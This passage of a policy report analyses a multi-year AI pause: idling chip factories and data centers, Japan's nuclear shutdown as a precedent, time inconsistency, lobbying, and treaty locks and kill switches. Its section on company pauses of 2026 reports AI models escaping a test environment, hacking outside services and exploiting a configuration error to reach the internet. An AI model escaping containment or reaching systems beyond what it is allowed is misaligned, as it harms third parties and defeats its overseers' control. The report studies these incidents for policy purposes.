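Advanced packaging plants have fewer alternatives because accelerators are their main business, though some server processors and networking chips need them too. Inspectors would have to keep visiting converted factories, since a line making phone chips could return to accelerators within months. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are currently easy to recognize by their large amount of HBM and specialized circuits. But their draft would end monitoring once a factory has converted under supervision, which would be too early for a pause of a year or two.

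### Stopping the lines

The largest chipmakers could afford to stop. If 70 percent of the cost of making accelerators continued while the lines were idle, mostly for machinery and staff, TSMC would spend about $5.5 billion a quarter on idle lines, under the same assumption about its revenue. Its other products would still leave it with an operating profit of around $6 billion a quarter, down from $27 billion. SK hynix had 114.5 trillion won in cash at the end of September, according to SK hynix (2026), enough to cover all its current operating costs for about 16 months with no sales.

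Nvidia would be in a harder position because it has promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If Nvidia still had to pay, the factories would have little reason to stop. If a government order released it from those promises, its suppliers would bear the loss, and some of them are expanding specifically for AI. Smaller suppliers that make packaging equipment or circuit-board materials might not survive two years without orders, and a chipmaker cannot restart without those suppliers.

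Restarting idle chip factories would also require experienced workers. A modern chip goes through hundreds of steps, and engineers continually adjust the machines to keep the share of defective chips low. Chipmakers could afford to keep them on, but some would leave if they had nothing to do for two years.

Factories have restarted after short stoppages. When a winter storm in February 2021 forced Samsung to shut its plant in Austin, Texas, production took about six weeks to return to nearly normal. A year-long stop would be harder to recover from, especially if operators turned off the air filtration that keeps dust away from the wafers. Even once every machine was ready, the first new wafers would spend three months in the factory and another month or two in packaging, testing and assembly.

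The table compares the choices. The return times are rough estimates based on these steps.

| Choice | Output of AI chips | Who bears most of the cost | Time to return to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and store the chips | Normal | Buyers of the stored chips | None |
| Cap output at replacement | About 7 percent | Nvidia and its suppliers | 5 to 6 months |
| Make other products | None | Nvidia and packaging companies | 5 to 6 months |
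| Stop, with machines and staff kept ready | None | Chipmakers and suppliers | 6 to 9 months |
| Stop, with machines off and staff dismissed | None | Workers and suppliers | 12 to 18 months |

Governments could shorten any of these delays by letting factories restart before the data centers did. A line that resumed making wafers six months before the end of the pause would deliver its first servers at about the time the pause ended.

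Whether to keep building new factories is a separate decision. TSMC has nearly 20 under construction, and one it has just decided to build in Tainan should begin production in the first half of 2028. SK hynix will put up buildings early but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. During a pause, chipmakers could finish the buildings and leave them empty.

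### How large would the overhang be?

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity normally multiplies by g each year. If production stays on trend for T years while the machines are idle, capacity at the end is g^T times what it was at the start. If production stops, capacity at the end is the starting amount minus whatever has failed.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that computing capacity had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's data center revenue grew more slowly, by 110 percent (2.1-fold) in the year to October 2026, but capacity should grow faster than revenue because newer chips do more work per dollar.

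Third, factories could keep running at the rate they had reached when the pause began, without expanding or introducing better chips. If capacity had grown smoothly until then, they would add ln(g) times the original capacity each year, or 1.19 times if g is 3.3. The table shows capacity as a multiple of its level at the start of the pause. The last row uses the earlier estimate that 2 percent of well-kept machines would need repair after two years.

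| Production during the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Continues on trend | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Stays at its starting rate | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Stops | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Most of the two-year overhang would come from new factories and better chips rather than from continued production at today's factories, so a government unwilling to close existing lines could still avoid most of it by freezing their output. If g were only 2, the first row would be 2 and 4, and the second 1.7 and 2.4.

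### Could a pause make progress faster?

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could lead to dangerously rapid progress once it ended, because developers could quickly use everything that had accumulated in the meantime. Sam Altman had argued earlier that year in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that developing advanced AI sooner might make progress more gradual, because there would be less unused computing to exploit.

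The objection is right that computing could grow faster after a pause. Without a pause, developers would build up to 11 times as much computing over two years, and researchers could study the models trained along the way. After a pause, developers might make the same increase in a few months, which would leave much less time to notice a problem and respond.

But the hardware alone would not put developers ahead of where they would have been without a pause, because they would have had the same 11-fold capacity by then and would have been using it as it was built. A pause could leave developers further ahead only if something else changed, such as governments buying more chips for storage than companies would have bought for use.

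Electricity would also slow the use of stored chips after a pause. Running two years of Nvidia's output at the October rate would take about 31 gigawatts of data center capacity. If construction had stopped too, owners could use most of the stored chips only to replace older machines.

One reply to Belrose is that companies would not order chips they could not use. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, said that if AI laboratories slowed the development of new models, chipmakers "would feel it quickly", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). But long-term contracts already cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, with deposits to ensure customers follow through. A company that expected the pause to end in a year might also keep ordering, because many of the chips would arrive just as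 it could use them. The reply is therefore more convincing for a long or uncertain pause than for a short one with a credible end date.

Governments could also release the stored chips gradually. If they let the computing in use grow by about 10.5 percent a month, it would resume its usual 3.3-fold yearly growth from where it had stopped. The stored chips would then take two years to come into use, and the pause would delay the growth of computing by two years instead of compressing it.

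A guarded store or locks with a separate license for each chip could release chips on such a schedule, but Buterin's shared authorization could not. Owners would dislike a staged release because each month in storage costs them rent.

The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per training run could also stay in force after the restart, so that owners could use the extra hardware to serve customers but not for larger training runs. But the ceiling would become less effective as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from the threefold figure mentioned earlier to 60-fold. After two years, a run at the ceiling could achieve what would once have taken 9 to 3,600 times as much computing. Research would probably slow while the machines were off, but Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research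 too.

### What if engineers keep designing better chips?

TSMC plans trial production with its next major manufacturing process, A14, in 2027 and full production in 2028. By the end of a two-year pause that began in early 2027, TSMC could therefore be making chips a generation ahead of those sitting idle in data centers.

The stored chips would become obsolete too. In the middle case of the earlier rent model, a chip made on the first day of the pause would lose 54 percent of its lifetime rent, the same as a new machine idled that day, while a chip made on the last day would lose nothing. If factories produced chips at a steady rate, the average loss would be about 30 percent. For $860 billion of stored Nvidia equipment, that would be more than $250 billion, assuming the equipment would otherwise have earned back its price.

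If chip design stopped, a stored chip would be nearly as useful as one made on the last day of the pause. Rents could still fall when owners put so many machines into use at once.

If engineers kept designing AI chips during the pause but factories made none, owners of existing accelerators would have a short advantage afterward. The new chips would take five or six months to make once production resumed, and until then customers would have to rent the old ones. Rents could fall quickly as better chips arrived.

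Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, as well as better ways of making them. This would be hard to enforce in design offices, where engineers can work on ordinary computers, but factories would be easier to watch. A company has to make test chips before it can be confident that a new design works, and very few factories can make them. If inspectors blocked test wafers for new accelerators, engineers could still draw up designs, but those designs would need months of testing and correction after the pause.

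## What happened when Japan idled its nuclear reactors?

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's power companies idled all of the country's nuclear reactors. Most stayed off far longer than the government or the industry had expected, and by late 2026 only 15 of the original 54 had restarted. The shutdown is probably the closest precedent for idling most of a country's AI data centers, because the owners had to maintain expensive machines for years while earning nothing from them. Imported gas, coal and oil replaced most of the missing electricity, which at first cost Japan about an extra 0.65 percent of GDP a year.

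### How the reactors stopped

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). About 160,000 people fled, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

The other plants shut down gradually, without a single order covering them all. Japanese reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident those that stopped did not get permission to restart. The nearest thing to an order came in May 2011, when the prime minister asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant, in an area where a large earthquake is likely within 30 years. He had no legal power to insist, but the company complied. The government then required a "stress test" of each idle reactor, a computer simulation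 of how its safety systems would cope with an extreme earthquake, flood or power failure. On May 5, 2012, the last running reactor, at Tomari on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped for inspection, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in over 40 years.

That lasted only two months. Two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, restarted in July 2012 under provisional safety rules and ran until they stopped for routine maintenance in September 2013, according to *Nuclear Power in Japan*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. By then a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, had issued stricter rules, and every reactor had to pass a new review. Japan went without nuclear power for almost two more years, until Kyushu Electric restarted the first reactor at its Sendai plant on August 11, 2015.

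### The fleet in late 2026

The World Nuclear Association's *Japan* lists 33 operable reactors as of October 1, 2026. The other 21 have closed for good, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi.

| Status | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Operable but still idle | 18 |
| Permanently closed | 21 |

The restarts came slowly. The eighth of the 15 reactors to restart returned to commercial operation in June 2018, more than seven years after the accident. The latest, unit 6 at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, restarted on January 21, 2026, after 13 years and 10 months offline, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy Aiming to Harness Nuclear Power* (2026). It was the first TEPCO reactor to run since 2012.

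Few of the 18 idle reactors are close to restarting. Operators had applied to restart ten of them by July 2026, but in September Chubu Electric withdrew its applications for two reactors at Hamaoka after it was found to have falsified earthquake data, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. That leaves eight, and possibly fewer, because the regulator found in 2024 that one of them, Tsuruga 2, stands above an active fault and does not meet its rules. No other restart is due before April 2027, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity*.

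### What the shutdown cost

Before the accident, reactors produced about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. Power companies replaced that power mainly by importing more fuel and running old gas, coal and oil plants, many of which had been idle. Fossil fuels' share of electricity rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. The table shows the government's estimates of the extra fuel cost by fiscal year, which begins in April.

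| Fiscal year | Extra fuel cost |
|---|---|
| 2011 | ¥2.3 trillion |
| 2012 | ¥3.1 trillion |
| 2013 | ¥3.6 trillion (about $35 billion) |
| 2014 | ¥3.4 trillion |
| 2016 | ¥1.3 trillion |

The 2014 figure comes from Wakeyama (2015), *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?*, and the 2016 figure from the Renewable Energy Institute (2016). Both sources come from the same pro-renewables research group, and both dispute the government's estimates. Lower electricity use and new solar and wind farms had made up for some of the lost nuclear power, but the government assumed that fossil fuels had replaced all of it.

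The cost of the shutdown also depended heavily on the price of the fuel that replaced nuclear power. Burning more fuel probably accounted for about ¥1.9 trillion of the increase in fiscal 2012, and higher prices for most of the rest. Cheaper imports explain much of the fall by 2016, when only a handful of reactors were running again.

Japan's trade deficit reached ¥11.5 trillion in 2013. World Nuclear News' *Japan continues to count cost of idled reactors* attributes most of the deficit, directly or indirectly, to the extra fuel. The fuel cost less than a third of that amount, so the claim is right only if the indirect effects were very large.

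Households paid more for electricity, especially where power companies had relied on reactors. The figures in the table come from *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019).

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
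| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Okinawa had no reactors, yet its electricity price rose 14 percent, mostly because oil had become more expensive. Prices elsewhere would probably have risen by a similar amount without the shutdown, so the shutdown may explain only about half of the rise in Kansai. But the effect has lasted. In January 2026, TEPCO's bills were at least 10 percent higher than those of Kansai Electric and Kyushu Electric, which had restarted more reactors.

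Power companies could not pass all of their costs on to customers, and in the early years they together lost about ¥1 trillion a year. In October 2012 the government expected the net assets of Kansai, Shikoku and Kyushu Electric to fall steeply by March 2013, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities brace for poor bottom lines* (2012).

Restarting a reactor also required $700 million to $1 billion of safety work. Eight companies expected to have spent ¥1.9 trillion on this work by March 2017. Chubu Electric spent ¥400 billion on a sea wall and other flood defenses at Hamaoka, but no reactor there has restarted.

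### Did higher prices cause deaths?

Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher electricity prices caused deaths because people heated their homes less. They studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Prices had been similar across Japan before the accident, then rose by different amounts at different times, depending mostly on how much each region had relied on reactors. The researchers could therefore compare cities with larger and smaller increases while adjusting for weather, season and national trends.

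The study found that a 10 percent price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3 percent, after a delay of up to two months because people react to their bills. It also found that each hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by 0.028 percent compared with an hour of mild weather. Cold was deadlier when electricity cost more, but only below freezing, and mainly through heart and circulatory disease.

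From these results, the researchers estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere faced the same temperatures and responded the same way.

The abstract of an early draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, stated that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The later abstract omits this claim, but the paper still makes the comparison. It puts deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim depends on the national estimate.

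The national estimate is the weakest part. Sapporo, in Hokkaido, has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, while cities in the Kansai region average 31, so the total depends a lot on where people live. The estimate also counts all price increases, including the part caused by expensive oil. Still, the main result hardly changed when the researchers left out the coldest regions. The mechanism seems believable, even if the total is uncertain. Winter heating subsidies might have prevented many of the deaths.

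Idling AI data centers would tend to lower electricity prices, so it would not cause this harm. The nearest equivalent would be harm to patients whose hospital lost an AI service it relied on.

### How the power companies survived

Japanese power companies still had electricity to sell. Until 2016 each region had only one supplier for households, so customers could not switch when prices rose. Before raising prices, a company had to apply to the government and show that it was cutting its own costs, so most of the increases came between 2012 and 2014. In the meantime the companies lost money and borrowed.

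TEPCO needed a rescue because it also had to compensate people who had fled and clean up the Fukushima plant. Its banks lent it about ¥2 trillion within weeks of the accident. In July 2012 the state bought ¥1 trillion of new shares and took control of the company. Two years later the state-owned Development Bank of Japan invested in Kyushu Electric and Hokkaido Electric.

The most unusual survivor is Japan Atomic Power, which owns reactors and sells their output to larger utilities. It has produced no electricity since 2011, but the utilities kept paying it basic fees of roughly ¥100 billion a year to maintain its plants, much as they would under a take-or-pay contract. Household customers ultimately paid for this.

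Before March 2015, a company that closed a reactor had to record the decommissioning cost all at once. The government then let companies spread the cost over up to ten years, and four companies soon announced that they would close five old reactors. The timing suggests that some owners had kept reactors classified as temporarily idle mainly to avoid reporting a loss. A data center owner could avoid reporting a loss in the same way, by classifying accelerators that became obsolete during a pause as temporarily idle.

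Few of these remedies would save a neocloud, because it would have nothing to sell during a pause. It would need outside money almost immediately, as TEPCO did.

### Faults and lost experience

An idle reactor still needs pumps to cool its used fuel, regular tests and staff on site at all hours. Even with this care, several reactors developed faults when they restarted:

- Sendai 1 had been running for about ten days in August 2015 when seawater leaked into its condenser, which turns steam back into water. Kyushu Electric delayed full power while it made repairs.
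- Takahama 4 shut down automatically in February 2016, three days after its restart, as operators were connecting it to the grid.
- Mihama 3 returned late from a stoppage in 2022 because of a water leak in an auxiliary building.
- Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had to stop soon after its restart in January 2026, when an alarm sounded as operators withdrew its control rods. It stopped generating again in March because of a damaged part between the generator and its grounding equipment.

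Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 began commercial operation on April 16, seven weeks late, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. That is a short delay after almost 14 years off. The faults at Sendai and Takahama and the one in March were outside the nuclear part of the plant, in equipment that any large power station has. An AI data center's pumps and electrical gear could have similar faults. However, the reactors' owners replaced and upgraded many parts while the reactors were off, so the restarts only partly show how well idle equipment keeps.

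Experience is harder to preserve. Someone who joined the unit 6 control room just after the reactor stopped in March 2012 could have worked there for over 13 years without ever running it. Power companies trained new operators on simulators and at plants that were still running, but a simulator does not reproduce every sound, smell or small irregularity of a real plant. A two-year pause would be too short to produce a generation of untrained data center staff, but if the pause were worldwide, new recruits would have almost no large clusters to learn on.

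### Why Ohi came back early

The government let Kansai Electric restart two reactors at Ohi because it feared blackouts. The company, which supplies Osaka and Kyoto, had got 44 percent of its electricity from reactors. The government expected that without them it would fall about 15 percent short of demand if the summer of 2012 was very hot. Ministers approved the restart in April, before the new regulator existed, and urged the local governor and mayor to agree. Both reactors were running within about three months, whereas later reviews took years.

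The government made no other exceptions that summer. The two reactors had a combined capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts, a small part of the national fleet, and they shut down again at their next inspection. The episode suggests that a government under pressure can make a narrow exemption without ending the wider shutdown. In an AI pause, services for hospitals or power grids would be the most likely candidates for exemption.

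### Why most reactors stayed off

Japan's government wanted to restart the reactors for most of this period. The Liberal Democratic Party, which was more favorable to nuclear power than the governing party it replaced, won 294 of 480 seats in the lower house in December 2012. In June 2014, three large business groups asked for an early restart and complained about the cost of imported fuel. Even so, no reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015.

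Restarts repeatedly fell behind forecasts and government targets. In July 2016 the Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese research body, estimated that 19 reactors could be running by March 2018, but only ten had restarted by June 2021. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made fuel scarcer, the prime minister set new targets for the next winter and summer, and the country missed them.

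The regulator caused some of the longest delays. It took 12 years to approve the basic safety case for Tomari 3. It also gave power companies five years to build facilities to protect each reactor against terrorist attack, and decided in 2019 to shut down any restarted reactor that missed the deadline. Mihama 3 had to shut down for this reason in October 2021, only about four months after it restarted.

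Courts could overrule both the regulator and the government. In March 2016 a district court ordered Kansai Electric not to run either of its two restarted Takahama reactors, so the company had to shut down the one that was running. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In 2022 another court barred Hokkaido Electric from running Tomari, and the ruling on appeal is due in January 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan holds drills for an accident at the Tomari nuclear power plant*.

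In practice, power companies also need the consent of local governments to restart a reactor, although this is not legally binding, according to JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2024), a list from the country's nuclear industry association. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had its design approval by October 2020 but did not restart for another five years. The regulator banned TEPCO from operating the plant until December 2023, and the governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, did not agree to the restart until November 2025.

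By then TEPCO had promised ¥100 billion to support local businesses and jobs, and the national government had offered to pay for evacuation routes, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*. MeteoWeb's *Nucleare, TEPCO riaccende i motori* (2026) reports that TEPCO expects the reactor to improve its finances by about ¥100 billion a year, so the company promised roughly one year of that benefit. Towns near idle data centers might also ask for something in return for allowing a restart, particularly where residents had opposed the site from the beginning.

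### Reactors and accelerators

A reactor can keep its value for decades. Under a law in force since June 2025, Japan does not count time offline toward a reactor's 60-year operating limit, so an owner can recover the lost years at the end. An accelerator's owner usually cannot make up lost time this way. In the middle case of the earlier rent model, an accelerator idle for as long as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 would earn less than 2 percent of its original rent, too little to justify switching it back on.

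Idling a gigawatt of reactors is also much cheaper than idling a gigawatt of AI computing. The Institute of Energy Economics estimated that stopping 1 gigawatt of nuclear capacity for a year raised fuel costs by about ¥60 billion, or roughly $550 million. Idling the example site would cost $8.7 billion a year, about 16 times as much. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the reactor figure is the price of replacing the lost output and the data center figure is the owner's cost of leaving its machines idle.

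Japan could replace its idled reactors by burning gas in old power stations, and customers received the same electricity as before. Idled data centers would often have no replacement at any price. During a worldwide pause, a company that relied on a large AI model could turn only to older software, small machines outside the pause or human workers. Japan's fuel bill was 0.65 percent of GDP, close to the low estimate of 0.7 percent for a one-year AI pause in the United States. Because AI services have so few substitutes, the cost of a pause could be closer to the high estimate of 4.5 percent.

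Japan's shutdown also had no planned end date, so it is weak evidence about whether a government would keep to one. It is better evidence about what happens when a restart needs the agreement of several institutions. A regulator, a court or a governor could keep a Japanese reactor idle even when the national government wanted it running. Buterin's remote lock would work similarly, because any one of three international bodies could prevent a restart. Japan's reactors were still useful after such delays, but a few extra years would leave most of today's accelerators worthless.

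## Would a pause last until its planned end?

A two-year pause could end early if owners, lenders and rival governments kept pressing for a restart. Owners and lenders would probably press hardest in the first year. The pause could also continue for years past its planned end if someone with a veto refused to end it. The rules that best prevent an early restart can also keep data centers from restarting on schedule.

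### A promise that becomes harder to keep

The best policy for a government to announce may not be the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it can happen even if the government's aims never change and it understands the economy well. People act on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the government can no longer influence those decisions, so it has less reason to keep its promise.

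One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody live there, but if people build houses anyway, it will build levees to protect them. People who foresee this build the houses. Data center owners could behave the same way. If they expected a government to give in after six months, they might keep ordering chips and borrowing money, and their growing losses would make the government more likely to give in.

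An example with invented figures shows how a two-year pause could end early. Suppose the pause costs $20 billion a month and brings safety benefits worth $15 billion a month. Another $300 billion in benefits comes from decisions people make in the first six months because they expect the pause to last the full two years. For instance, chipmakers cancel new factories and AI researchers retrain to work on safety.

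| | Benefit of early decisions | Monthly benefits | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause lasts two years, as promised | $300 billion | $360 billion | $480 billion | +$180 billion |
| It ends at month six, to everyone's surprise | $300 billion | $90 billion | $120 billion | +$270 billion |
| It ends at month six, as everyone expected | None | $90 billion | $120 billion | −$30 billion |

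When the government reconsiders at month six, it already has the $300 billion. The remaining 18 months would cost $360 billion and bring in only $270 billion, so it would do better to stop. But if chipmakers and researchers expected this, they would not change their plans, and the pause would do more harm than good. The government could have gained $180 billion if it had been able to make a binding commitment at the start.

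The problem disappears if each month of the pause is worth more than it costs, because the government would then want to continue. Buterin's pause would meet this condition if, as he expects, a year in "wartime mode" is enormously valuable. But people might not stay in that mode for two years, especially if nothing alarming happened during the pause.

### When is a change of mind reasonable?

Ending a pause early does not always break a commitment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two economists won the Nobel prize, explains that time inconsistency does not come from a government's freedom to react to unforeseen events. In the example, however, nothing unexpected has happened by month six.

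Before ending the pause early, the government can ask whether it would have accepted the same reason on the first day. Everyone knew then that owners would lose rent, so that loss is a poor reason to stop at month six. New information could justify a new plan, for example if researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI or inspectors discovered that a rival had been training models in secret.

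A government can write such exceptions into the law from the start. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule may set different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers choose them in advance. Suppose researchers had a one-in-ten chance of solving the control problem within six months, and the law ended the pause early only if they did. Chipmakers would still face a 90 percent chance of a full two-year pause, so most would probably still cancel their factories.

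Elections are hard to plan for. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration can alter people's expectations immediately. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives every two years, so a two-year pause would include a congressional election. If the party leading in the polls promised a restart, companies might begin ordering chips before the election.

### Sunk costs and the pressures that remain

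An owner who leaves the machines idle loses what they could still earn. The owner might also argue that $40 billion is too much money to leave idle, but that money is a sunk cost, already spent and unrecoverable whether the machines run or not.

The same mistake could prolong a pause. Eighteen months into a two-year pause, a government might want to finish so that the earlier losses were not wasted, but finishing would not recover them. It should continue only if the benefits of the last six months justify their cost. Those benefits include protecting the government's reputation, since companies would have less reason to believe its next announcement of a pause if it ended this one early.

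The table shows how the pressures change at the example site. It uses the middle case of the earlier rent model, in which rents fall 26 percent a year and the computing equipment would have earned back its $28 billion cost. The debt column assumes the owner pays nothing on $28 billion of loans at 8 percent. The last column assumes chip production stays on trend.

| Month | Rent lost per month | Rent saved by restarting now | Debt with unpaid interest | World computing capacity compared with the start |
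|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $840 million | $15.1 billion | $28.0 billion | 1 |
| 6 | $720 million | $10.5 billion | $29.1 billion | 1.8 times |
| 12 | $620 million | $6.4 billion | $30.2 billion | 3.3 times |
| 18 | $530 million | $3.0 billion | $31.4 billion | 6.0 times |
| 24 | $460 million | None | $32.7 billion | 10.9 times |

The owner gains less from an early restart as the pause goes on, because more of the rent is already lost. Loan deadlines also come early in the pause. A neocloud could default within three months, and an AI laboratory that still had to pay for its computing might run out of money around month eight. After that, many of the weakest companies would already have failed, and the lenders who had taken their chips would be asking for a restart. Customers might press less for a restart in the second year, once they had hired people to replace the lost AI services.

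Stored chips, by contrast, would make restarting more tempting as the pause went on. By month 18, a restart could bring into use six times as much computing as governments had switched off, so the first country to restart could gain far more than it could have at month six. If chip factories had only maintained their starting rate of production, capacity would be 2.8 times its original level, and the temptation would be smaller.

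### Who would lobby for a restart?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, people benefit whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others.

A data center owner would have a much stronger financial reason to fight a pause than any one member of the public would have to defend it. At month six, the owner of the example site could save $10.5 billion by restarting immediately. Spending $100 million on lobbying would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a restart by one percentage point. Suppose that completing the pause is worth $1,000 to every American, or more than $300 billion in total. If someone gave $100 to a campaign to keep the pause going, and the gift raised the campaign's chance of success by one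 in a million, the donor's expected gain would be a tenth of a cent.

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. Their leaders tend to believe in the technology and expect large personal rewards from it. He warns that the companies could also use their models to influence public opinion, and cites a case in which one company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. They would have little computing power for such a campaign in a full shutdown, but plenty if governments let existing models keep running.

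Lenders might argue for ending a pause early more persuasively than the AI companies, because they include insurers and pension funds, which could speak for policyholders and retired workers. Chipmakers, construction unions and power plant owners would have reasons to join them. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea might make the same case directly to the US and Chinese governments.

The owners could still lose, even if Olson's argument is right. Japan's power companies and business groups wanted the country's reactors restarted, but most stayed off. Some organized groups would benefit from an AI pause, such as phone makers that need cheaper memory and unions whose members fear losing their jobs to AI. If a frightening incident had caused the pause, voters might follow the issue closely for a while, but they would probably lose interest before the owners did.

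### How one restart could lead to others

A government that stayed in the pause after a rival had left would still bear the cost of idle data centers while the rival advanced. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They worry that if one country left their proposed treaty to race toward superintelligence, others might follow.

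Even a rumor that the pause was ending could start a race to restart data centers. A government that had kept its sites in warm idle could have them fully running about ten weeks before one that had chosen cold idle. If rivals saw that government hiring technicians and testing pumps, they might begin preparing too, and each side would see the other's preparations as evidence that the pause was about to end. Countries could reduce this risk by requiring the same kind of idling everywhere and giving each other advance notice of maintenance.

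A fixed end date also gives countries less reason to comply as it approaches. In a two-year pause, a country that restarts at month six can expect others to do the same, so it loses 18 months of their restraint, but at month 23 it loses only one. If every government expects the others to leave in the last month, each has a reason to leave the month before. Penalties that continue after the planned end, such as losing access to stored chips, would make leaving late less attractive.

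### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026, but none idled its whole fleet. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks but continued smaller training runs and tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

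OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of the largest on August 28. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it had also stopped its models in research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It let this work resume case by case, and said the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

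The next pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

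OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to continue. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

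Anthropic reported a similar step in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings where models practice tasks) for several weeks.

These episodes are weak evidence about a two-year pause. The companies could keep serving customers, so they did not face the loss of income that would drive most of the lobbying in a full shutdown. They could also end each pause when they chose. The episodes do suggest that a company will accept delay when it has a specific fault to fix and can tell when it is fixed.

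In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its broader pledge to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that one developer's pause might not make the world safer if others carried on. This looks a lot like time inconsistency, because Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the pledge. The company could reply that it had hoped rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, and that their failure to do so was new evidence. A worldwide pause would remove much of this excuse, but only while every major country took part.

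### Making an early restart harder

Legislatures can repeal their own laws, so a government that wanted others to believe its pause would last would have to give up some control over the restart. Buterin's remote lock would let any one of three international bodies veto it.

Suppose that at month six each body has a 30 percent chance of favoring a restart, and at month 24 an 80 percent chance. If they decide independently, the number of signatures required has a large effect:

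| Signatures required | Chance of a restart at month six | Chance of a restart at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3% | 51% |
| Any two | 22% | 90% |
| Any one | 66% | 99% |

Requiring all three signatures protects well against an early restart but leaves about an even chance that the pause will overrun. A better rule might require all three before the planned end and only two afterward. Chips could enforce such a rule if they had clocks that their owners could not change.

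The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the limits to be relaxed permanently only if both the United States and China agree. The head of the treaty's technical body can change some limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must place its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the two countries, or make them permanently inoperable. In a two-year pause, a withdrawal announced after the first year would not take effect before the planned end, so the rule would keep a law-abiding country in the treaty for most of the pause. It would not stop a government willing to ignore the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept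 building weapons despite sanctions.

As a stronger measure, they suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's machines. That would make leaving much less attractive, but an accident or false alarm could destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Their treaty would also allow military strikes as a last resort against a country that appeared to be developing superintelligence. Few governments would believe that threat if the violation were restarting customer service models a few months early.

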